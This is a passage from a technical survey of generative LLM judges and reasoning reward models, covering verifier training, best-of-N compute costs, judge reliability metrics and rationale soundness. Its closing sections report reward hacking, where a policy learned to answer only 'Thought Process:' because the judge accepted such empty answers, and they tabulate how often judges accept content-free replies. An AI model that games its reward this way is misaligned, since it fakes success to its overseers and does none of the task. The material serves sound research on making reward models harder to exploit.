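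Another example from the paper falls between these cases. The solver made a mistake in rearranging the equation of a line. The generative verifier's average score for the solution was 0.438, equivalent to 14 approvals out of 32, compared with 0.827 from the discriminative verifier. The generative verifier's average correctly favored rejection, but a developer who sampled only one rationale might have accepted this wrong answer nearly half the time.

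The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the thousands of rationales they needed to train the judge. They showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer and asked it to check another solution against it. They then kept only the rationales that ended in the right verdict. Without the reference, this filter would have let through many poor rationales, because there are only two verdicts and a model that guesses is right half the time. They removed the reference before training so that the judge learned to work without it. Training on several rationales per solution helped further, perhaps because their individual errors partly cancelled out.

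They also trained the same model to solve problems. The combined loss is

L = L_verify + w · L_solve

where w sets how much weight the solving examples receive. Learning to solve made the model a better judge on every task they tried, although too many solving examples made it worse. Learning to judge also made it a better solver.

### What the best-of-N results were

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by having it pick the best of several answers to each problem, a method called best-of-N. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73 percent with one answer per problem and 93.4 percent when a 9-billion-parameter judge picked the answer. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, a judge trained only on grade-school problems raised the share solved from 28 to 44.6 percent.

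Much of this improvement comes simply from using a verifier to choose among several answers. On abstract algebra questions, a single answer was right 37.9 percent of the time. A discriminative verifier raised this to 50.0 percent and the reasoning judge to 53.5 percent, so the written reasoning accounts for 3.5 of the 15.6 points. The reasoning judge's advantage was smaller on easier material, at half a point in elementary mathematics.

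The models are old and the benchmarks are now easy. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, before any post-training, scores 92.6 percent on GSM8K, almost the score that Gemini 1.0 Pro needed many attempts and a judge to reach. The method has lasted better than the scores. It still seems informative that the fine-tuned Gemma judges, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to do the same job, even though Gemini was the more capable model and had written the rationales they were trained on.

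### A judge that writes its own criteria

A solution to a word problem is right or wrong, but a judge of open requests also has to decide what makes an answer good. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria, called principles, for each request. It then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. This format works for any number of answers, including a single one, which a judge that only picks a winner can't rate.

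A small preliminary experiment suggested that the quality of the principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 percent of the time without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8 percent. For Google's Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 percent. A judge in use could not filter this way, because it would not have the correct verdicts. The researchers therefore tried to teach the judge to write good principles, using a procedure called self-principled critique tuning.

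The researchers started with rejection fine-tuning. An older DeepSeek model made three attempts at writing principles, critiques and scores for each training example. The researchers discarded attempts that ranked the answers wrongly. They also dropped examples on which all three attempts were right, since a model would learn little from such easy ones. When they tried giving the model the correct verdict in advance, it sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks.

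They next trained the judge with GRPO. The judge wrote four assessments of each example, and a simple rule gave an assessment +1 if it scored the best answer strictly above the others and −1 otherwise. If an example had only one answer, the score had to match the correct label to get +1. They needed a fairly strong KL penalty because the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of comparison, such as ordinary chat, with a weaker one.

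The finished judge averaged 69.9 percent across four benchmarks. It scored 67.5 without the principles and 68.7 without the fine-tuning on filtered critiques. Reinforcement learning raised the score more when the judge had not had that fine-tuning, from 66.1 to 68.7.

The researchers then sampled 32 assessments of each answer and added up the scores. Besides averaging out errors, this gives a finer scale. Two answers that both score 8 out of 10 are tied, but their totals over 32 assessments will probably differ. This voting raised the average to 71.0 percent. They also trained a second reward model to predict whether an assessment had reached the correct verdict, and counted only the 16 assessments it rated highest. This raised the average to 72.8, above GPT-4o's 71.3. The filter, which is itself a model that outputs only a number, added 1.8 points, more than the 1.1 added by voting. DeepSeek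 later used a related check on its judge of mathematical proofs.

DeepSeek-GRM has a weakness that matters for reasoning and isn't visible in its average scores. On a benchmark of tasks with verifiable answers, it scored 59.8 percent, or 63.2 percent with voting and the filter. A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 66.7 percent. Liu and colleagues had trained the scalar model from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, on compatible data. They suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of a correct solution, while a judge that writes must reason well enough to check one. They found that showing the judge a reference answer or letting it reason for longer reduced the problem.

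### Training a judge on its own verdicts

The reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-GRM uses the training loop described earlier, with the judge as the model being trained. Once people have labelled one of two responses as better, a program can easily check whether the judge picked that one. This works even for tasks like essay writing, where no program can check whether the response itself is good.

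*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters on pairs of answers. Each judge first classifies the request. If it involves mathematics, code or several steps of deduction, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. Otherwise it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

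Before this, the researchers asked stronger models to justify known verdicts and fine-tuned the general-purpose models on about 8,700 of these assessments. In one example, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the longer and tidier list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40 percent and chose the other, and its assessment criticised the longer list for including "vision loss" and skin lesions as symptoms when they are not typical of the disease. The criticism of "vision loss" is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The reward would not have penalised this, since the program checks only the verdict.

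A selection of their results compares the judges with scalar reward models. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Number | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Number | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Text | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
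| RM-R1, 7 billion | Reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, from a reasoning model | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

Averaged over three benchmarks, the best RM-R1 judge scored 81.5 percent, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model, INF-ORM. All of the advantage comes from RM-Bench, which requires the most reasoning of the three. The judge scored 91.8 percent on its mathematics problems, compared with 73 for the previous best model. INF-ORM scored higher on the other two benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 was worse than the similar-sized Skywork model on two benchmarks and level with it on the third. A small judge may not be able to solve the problems it has to judge, in which case its written reasoning is little help in scoring them.

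These models differ in their training data as well as their output, so a comparison within Chen and colleagues' own set-up is more informative. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data, fine-tuning one to give its verdict immediately and using their full method to train the other to reason first. The reasoning judge averaged 81.2 percent and the other copy 77.4. Its lead was half a point on RewardBench, 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

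They conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough without the fine-tuning on stronger models' assessments. In their own RewardBench results, though, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the improvement, raising the original model's score from 85.8 percent to 89.5, compared with 91.4 for the full method. The fine-tuning may have mattered more for stability. In a smaller model trained without it, the reward dropped sharply near the end of the run.

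*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) also turned checkable and open-ended prompts into judging tasks with a known verdict. It tested judges that compare two answers and judges that score a single answer. The judges learned to outline criteria, write reference answers and recheck whether an answer was correct; RM-R1 is prompted to take similar steps. The J1 judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

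Researchers have since extended reasoning judges to other settings. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes a reasoning judge for images and text, as well as systems that score the individual steps of an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task. One of these systems uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge without training it to judge.

Training a judge to reason does not guarantee that it will judge well. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several 7-billion-parameter reasoning judges on eight sets of chat and instruction-following comparisons. RM-R1 averaged 66.4 percent, RRM 60.4 and JudgeLRM 53.7. A version of RM-R1 that started from a reasoning model averaged only 58.6, although the equivalent 32-billion-parameter version had performed best in the original RM-R1 paper. These sets contain little mathematics,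 where a reasoning model may have the advantage.

### When to judge and when to sample again

Most of the methods above become more accurate with more computation. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they raised the judge's output limit from 512 tokens to 8,192, and DeepSeek-GRM improved with more votes. But a developer could use the same computation to generate more answers. For questions with a short final answer, majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, without needing a judge.

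Zhang and colleagues reported that their judge matched a discriminative verifier's best-of-32 score on MATH with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five per problem. That count doesn't include the rationales the judge writes, which would number about 160 per problem at 32 rationales per solution.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included this cost. Two of them had also worked on *Generative Verifiers*. If the same model writes S solutions and V rationales for each one, the total cost is proportional to

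C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a rationale divided by the length of a solution. For their fine-tuned judges λ was 2, because a careful check tends to be longer than the solution. With 32 rationales, judging one solution costs 64 times as much as writing it. A budget that pays for four solutions and their rationales would pay for 260 solutions without a judge.

Given equal computation, majority voting beat the judge until the budget became large. The table shows how much computation the judge needed, as a multiple of what majority voting used.

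| Model and benchmark | To match majority voting | To exceed its best score | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The last two rows use judges with no special training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already checks its own work as it solves a problem, still followed the same pattern. Some of the gains are very small. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so a gain of 1.7 percent is about two problems.

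Judging eventually outperforms majority voting because majority voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions in these experiments. If the most common answer is wrong, sampling more solutions doesn't help, but a good judge can pick out a correct solution that the model rarely writes. This also explains why judging helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with gains of up to 30 percent relative to majority voting. The quality of the judge also matters, since a prompted judge needed up to 16 times as much computation as a fine-tuned one to reach the same score.

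The researchers estimated how a developer who does use a judge can best divide a compute budget, C. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution as C^0.39, so ten times the compute allows about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each.

These results don't show when to use a judge on tasks without short answers. Majority voting needs matching final answers, and two essays or proofs are unlikely to be identical. The trade-off is also different in training, where the policy has to generate a group of answers anyway and each one needs a reward. With λ at 2, generating one rationale per answer triples the compute used to generate text, and 32 rationales per answer multiply it by 65. Huang's hybrid avoided most of this extra compute because its judge was small and evaluated only the answers the rules had rejected.

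Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledged that generative judges' slowness hindered their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. They noted that a judge can write eight assessments in parallel with little extra delay, though this doesn't reduce the computation. Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce it by training a judge to replace the written text with a short sequence of vectors, each a weighted mixture of the model's internal representations of words. With five votes per comparison, this cut the judge's running time by a factor of 6 to 7. Average accuracy was 69.0 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for a text-writing judge with the same base model and training data.

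This saving means losing the readable assessment. A separate model can reconstruct the text from the vectors, but Yuan and colleagues measured its faithfulness on vectors derived from a teacher's written assessments. It is less clear how well the reconstructed text would explain a verdict the judge reached by itself.

### What best-of-N gains say about training

A judge that improves best-of-N results can rank a model's ordinary answers, which a good reward must also do. But the solver stays fixed in these tests, so it has no chance to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

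This makes a large difference for rare errors. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that always leads the judge to score the answer too high. A set of 32 samples would include that phrase about 0.3 percent of the time, so the flaw would hardly affect a best-of-32 score. A training run on the scale of *DeepSeekMath*, with 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each, would produce the phrase about 900 times even if training never made it more common. Each time, the high score would make the policy more likely to use the phrase again.

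Questions that the policy can't solve also affect best-of-N and training differently. If all the sampled answers are wrong, best-of-N returns a wrong answer whichever one the judge prefers, so a judge that approves some of them scores no worse than a perfect judge. In training, however, a single false approval on such a question can cause a large update.

In their early papers, both Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues left the use of their judges in reinforcement learning to future work. Raychev's experiments with stories give a reason for caution, since the reasoning judges were more accurate offline but mostly worse when used as rewards.

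### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek has since used generative judges to train a major model, DeepSeek-V4. According to its report on the model, DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has replaced conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model. It prepares training data with rubrics, and the generative reward model evaluates the policy's answers against them.

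DeepSeek uses the same network as both judge and policy, and applies reinforcement learning to its judging as well as its answers. This extends the joint training in *Generative Verifiers*, where one model learned both tasks from written examples. DeepSeek claims that its method gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

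A separate judge can fall behind as the policy improves, a problem *DeepSeekMath* had already noted. If one network serves as both policy and judge, it gets better at both jobs, and the developer doesn't have to keep a second model in memory. However, a misconception that leads the model to write a wrong answer could also lead it to approve that answer. The judge may also show self-preference bias, since it is reading text from its own network. And because every update to the policy also changes the judge, the judge could unintentionally become more lenient during the run.

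DeepSeek's description of the method includes no experiment that would separate these possibilities. It gives no comparison with a separate judge or a scalar reward model, no accuracy figures for the judge, and no check for reward hacking. DeepSeek also doesn't specify how it rewards the judging itself. The benchmark results don't show how much the judge contributed, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then distilled more than ten of them into the final model.

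## Measuring whether the judge's verdicts and reasons are right

To measure a judge's reliability before a training run, a developer needs answers whose correctness is already known, preferably ones the policy wrote.

### Measures of a judge's verdicts

The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, but it can be very misleading when most of the answers are wrong. For example, if a policy writes 2,000 answers to hard questions and only 100 are right, a judge with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate accepts 90 of the right answers and 95 of the wrong ones. The judge is about 95 percent accurate, yet only 49 percent of the answers it rewards are correct. A judge that rejected every answer would be slightly more accurate, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

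Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree with the correct labels, and pₑ is the share that would be expected to agree if the judge accepted the same number of answers at random. In the example, pₒ is 0.948 and pₑ is 0.867, so kappa is 0.61. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of 0.

The table shows the same judge with policies of different strength.

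| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy | Kappa | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 82% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 49% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 15% |

The judge's accuracy goes up as the reward gets worse. Recall and the false positive rate are more useful to report, because a developer can combine them with the policy's own success rate. In every row, the judge is 18 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so the policy can still learn if the judge's errors have nothing in common. But if the policy solves only 5 percent of problems, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.5 percent for 90 percent of the rewarded answers to be right. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes a test with about 600 wrong answers, even if the judge rejects all of them.

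*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports how often eight judges wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected citations when checking whether sources were relevant and supported the claims that cited them. The researchers treat these error rates as measures of what a training loop would over-reward and under-reward. Two of the judges had also helped produce the correct labels, which could make their error rates look too low, although people decided some of the labels.

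A judge should also give the same verdict when it reads the same answer again. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) names accuracy and consistency as the two main attributes of a reliable verifier. Running the judge several times on each answer is an easy way to measure consistency, but consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, since a judge that always accepts the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent.

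To test a judge that compares two answers for order bias, a developer can swap the answers and count how often the preferred one changes. To test for length bias, the developer can pad one answer with redundant text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this on pairs of summaries, with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Padding shifted between 4 and 11 percent of verdicts toward the longer summary. When the researchers told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift grew to between 9 and 14 percent, even though conciseness was one of the criteria.

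### Where judges stand on current benchmarks

JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is objectively correct. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 59.8 percent for GPT-4o, 78.8 for a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 82.0 for the paper's own 30-billion-parameter judge. *VERA* (2026) reports 57.2 percent for its 8-billion-parameter judge and 62.1 for its 14-billion-parameter judge. *VERA* uses a 350-item subset and combines the verdicts from both answer orders, so the two papers' scores may not be comparable.

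In RewardBench 2, most prompts come with one good answer and three worse ones. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split these into pairs and found that most strong models picked the better answer 90 to 93 percent of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 85 percent, so the pairwise test hardly separates it from the strong models. Picking the best of all four answers is harder. A judge that is right on 90 percent of pairs would put the good answer first only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

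Other benchmarks more closely match what a judge does in reasoning training. VerifyBench tests judges that have a reference answer, and ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* notes that most of the reasoning in earlier verification benchmarks is elementary.

Hard2Verify is a more difficult test of whether a judge can find the faulty steps in a solution. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports balanced F1 scores of 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.4 for GLM-5.2, the best open model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than all three. A judge cannot do well on balanced F1 by approving every step or rejecting every step. Each score comes from only about 200 records, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. All four models have since had successors, but the results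 suggest that strong models earlier in 2026 still found it difficult to check hard reasoning step by step.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce different results in training. Lai and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B. The two judges' accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three preference benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

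The two judges differed much more in their reasons. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict, then check whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive points. In their example of what they call spurious correctness, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. On HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared answers and explained their preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40 percent.

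Wang, Liu and colleagues compared judges with the human explanations in HelpSteer3 more directly. They call their measure rationale consistency and compute it as follows:

1. GPT-5 breaks the human comments on a pair of answers into separate, specific reasons and drops vague ones. The researchers keep pairs with three to seven reasons, 1,000 pairs in all.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and gives a verdict.
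3. Another language model scores how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, from 0 to 1. It matches each reason at most once, so one broad remark can't earn credit several times.
4. The researchers add up the scores of the best set of matches, divide by the number of human reasons, and average over all pairs.

In one pair, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human experts preferred answer B for four reasons, among them that A left out the product's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 gave three of the four reasons, including the missing name and the excess length, and scored 0.75. o3-mini cited B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", and scored 0. A policy trained against o3-mini might learn to write such headings without keeping to the limit.

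Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy, but its rationale consistency was much lower. Replacing the matching model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores.

Even the best models scored only about 0.4. Most of their reasons could still be right, because a judge loses credit for every human reason it leaves out and gets none for a valid point that the experts missed. The score would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how well one human expert's reasons match another's. Wang, Liu and colleagues call low consistency with high accuracy "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model is hiding its real goals during training, but nothing in these results suggests that the judges were hiding anything.

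Lai and colleagues' results on HelpSteer3 also show how much the reasons of equally accurate judges can differ.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of those with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 75.9% | 24.9% |
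| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, from a reasoning model | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The researchers conclude that models which reason before answering give sounder reasons. GPT-5 and Claude did, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three benchmarks. The specialised judges at the bottom of the table were trained to reason about verdicts, but they gave unsound reasons more often than most of the general models. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons, 5.6 percent, but it had written the reference explanations and graded the judges against them.

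### Rewarding the judge for its reasons

The reward for RM-R1 and similar judges depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it by choosing a winner based on superficial features and then writing reasons to fit that choice. Several 2026 studies therefore add a reward for the reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns nothing however good its reasons are. The reward for reasons is average precision, which gives more credit to matches near the top of the judge's list. If the experts gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them, first and third on its list, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matches are fourth and fifth, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

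*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that write several criteria, decide which answer is better on each, and then pick an overall winner. Its method, STEP-GRM, rewards the judge when its decision on a criterion matches that of a separate 4-billion-parameter model. This checker is given both answers and one criterion, but not the judge's other decisions or its overall verdict. If the judge favours answer A on every criterion just because it has already chosen A, it loses reward wherever the checker's decision differs. A second part of the training uses reference rubrics to teach the judge which criteria to choose.

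In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each one as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting. It then turns the material differences into criteria and compares the answers on them. As in Wang's method, the reward multiplies the verdict's correctness by how well the judge's points match the reference points. The trainer counts only as many of the judge's points as there are reference points. Without this cap, the judge learned to list 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, which is a small case of reward hacking.

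These studies and *R-Align* compared training on verdicts alone with training that also rewards reasons. All the results below are from HelpSteer3.

| Study | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Correct decisions on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
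| Chen, Huang and colleagues | Unsound reasons among correct verdicts | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | Unsound reasons among correct verdicts | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in all four comparisons. It made the verdicts slightly more accurate in the last three, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent after training on verdicts alone, and fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons.

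Lai reports an exception, in which training an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone slightly reduced the share of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3. The four studies are also not fully independent, because they all trained Qwen models and used some of the same data.

Rewarding a judge's reasons also improved its verdicts. On JudgeBench, Wang's 30-billion-parameter judge scored 75.7 percent when training rewarded only its verdicts and 82.0 percent when training also rewarded its reasons. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 70.0 to 79.1 percent.

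### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

All these measures compare the judge's reasons with reasons a person or a stronger model considers good. They don't establish that the judge reached its verdict because of the reasons it gave. A judge could choose an answer because it is longer and then list the same factual errors an expert would.

One way to test a judge's verdicts and reasons is to change something that shouldn't matter while keeping the answers the same. Tapwal and colleagues gave their judges two summaries with the same content and varied the labels attributing each one to a language model or an older program. In one test, the judges saw swapped labels first and then the true ones. When they gave only a verdict and a short explanation, they changed their verdict 76 to 85 percent of the time. Their explanations were about the quality of the summaries, which had not changed.

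The explanations also changed a lot when the verdict stayed the same. The distance between the old and new explanations averaged between 0.75 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical. These figures are hard to interpret, because values this high would mean by the scale's definition that the explanations were close to opposites. In two of the five models, a noticeable share of the new explanations leaned toward whatever the label suggested. Few or none did in the other three.

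Tapwal and colleagues reduced these effects by making the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Judges using this method changed their verdict in only 5 to 22 percent of cases after seeing the true labels, and padding a summary shifted at most 2 percent of verdicts. Part of this stability comes from the judges calling 82 to 94 percent of the pairs equal. That was correct for these summaries, but a judge that did the same with answers of different quality would provide a poor reward. The study covers only small models and summaries, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs or calculate confidence intervals. True labels moved the direct verdicts in the expected direction but swapped labels hardly did, so the results are not entirely consistent.

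A written rationale is therefore weak evidence of how a judge reached its verdict. It is slightly better evidence when the reasons come before the verdict, because they can then influence it, as they did when the reasoning of Huang's judge led it to accept an opening brace. But the model may favour one answer before it writes the first reason. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used a hidden hint to reach an answer and didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning.

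The rationale is still useful for finding mistakes. If a judge writes that an answer is within 100 characters, a program can count them. If the claim is false, the developer has found a mistake, whether or not the claim caused the verdict.

### Whether better reasons make a judge harder to exploit

A judge that bases its verdicts on the right reasons is plausibly harder to game. If a task sets a character limit, a policy has to keep to the limit to satisfy a judge that counts the characters, but it can satisfy a judge that only checks for a heading about the limit by writing that heading.

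Lai and colleagues measured how often each judge was right for sound reasons, and compared this with the average benchmark score of the policy trained with that judge. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for the accuracy of verdicts alone. But it is based on only a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on the measure they were testing. The collapse under RRM-32B isn't conclusive either, because that judge differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training as well as in its reasons.

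Their comparison of matched judges is more informative. They trained two judges from the same model on the same data, rewarding one for its verdicts only and the other for its verdicts and reasons, and used each to train a policy. Policies trained with the second judge averaged higher across eight benchmarks, at 59.7 against 57.6 with 8-billion-parameter judges and 61.7 against 59.4 with 14-billion-parameter judges. As with Huang's fine-tuned verifier, a better test score did not make the smaller verdict-only judge a better source of reward. Training on verdicts alone raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but its policy scored slightly lower than one trained with the original judge, 57.6 against 58.1.

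These policies improved mainly on open-ended chat benchmarks that also use language models as judges. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and GPQA, every policy in the matched comparison scored below the starting model. The training prompts were ordinary user requests, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the judges would work as rewards for mathematics.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also used their judges to train policies. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy scored 41.1 percent before this training, 62.0 percent after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1 percent after training with the judge that had also learned from reasons. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1 and 21.2 percent respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. The policies trained for only 90 steps, fewer than it took for Huang's judge to fail,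 so training may have ended before either policy learned to exploit its judge.

The tests of STEP-GRM and RIGHTDIFF give even less information about exploitation. In both, the judge picked the better answer in each of a set of pairs, and the policy then learned from those choices through offline DPO. The judge never scored new answers from the policy during training, so the policy had no opportunity to learn which wrong answers the judge would accept. The policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judges averaged 48.8 and 48.7 percent across two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 percent for the policy trained with a scalar reward model. The 4-billion-parameter judges produced no gain over the scalar model.

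There is reasonable evidence that rewarding a judge's reasons makes the judge a better source of reward for chat, but no direct evidence that it makes the judge harder to exploit. A direct test would train policies against matched judges like those of Wang or Lai for many hundreds of steps, with an independent evaluator scoring the answers throughout.

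## Testing the judge with answers that contain no solution

The tests described so far measure a judge on answers that a person or model wrote as a real attempt at the task. A policy in training can output anything, including a single punctuation mark, and the judge may accept it.

Ordinary test sets rarely reveal that a judge accepts empty answers, because their answers come from solvers attempting the questions. Hardly any solver replies with a bare colon, so accepting one barely affects a judge's score. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3 percent on VerifyBench, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones (kappa 0.88). Yet *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model accepted about two thirds of answers with no content, even though it was given the reference answer.

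In training, a policy can earn more reward by writing only an opening phrase than by trying to solve the questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge accepts 95 percent of right answers, 5 percent of ordinary wrong answers, and 70 percent of answers that consist only of an opening phrase. A policy that tries every question and solves 40 percent of them earns an average reward of 0.41. If it wrote only the opening phrase, it would earn 0.70.

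### A policy that stopped solving problems

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with the reference. In one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty.

They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with only the words "Thought Process:" and most of the others with a similar phrase. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these answers.

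The policy probably found this exploit easily, because many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase and it only had to stop writing early. The collapse was not inevitable, since the researchers also show a run that did not collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs against another judge, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### How often judges accepted empty answers

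To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten answers with no content. Some were punctuation marks or a blank space, and the others were opening phrases in English or the word "solution" in another language. They paired each answer with every question in five test sets. Two sets cover many subjects, and three cover mathematics, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. The general-purpose judges received the question, the answer and the reference, and had to reply only yes or no. Their prompt included an instruction to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

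The table shows the percentage of these answers that a selection of judges accepted. The first figure is the average over the ten answers, and the figure in brackets is for the one accepted most often.

| Judge | Multi-subject set | MATH | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 (79.7) | 87.7 (92.4) | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 (70.5) | 78.7 (88.6) | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 (15.7) | 22.1 (31.0) | 12.6 |
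| GPT-4o | 10.4 (28.9) | 17.5 (42.6) | 14.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 (3.4) | 6.3 (15.2) | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 (4.1) | 25.6 (57.7) | 12.4 |
| general-verifier | 4.6 (26.7) | 13.8 (66.8) | 9.7 |
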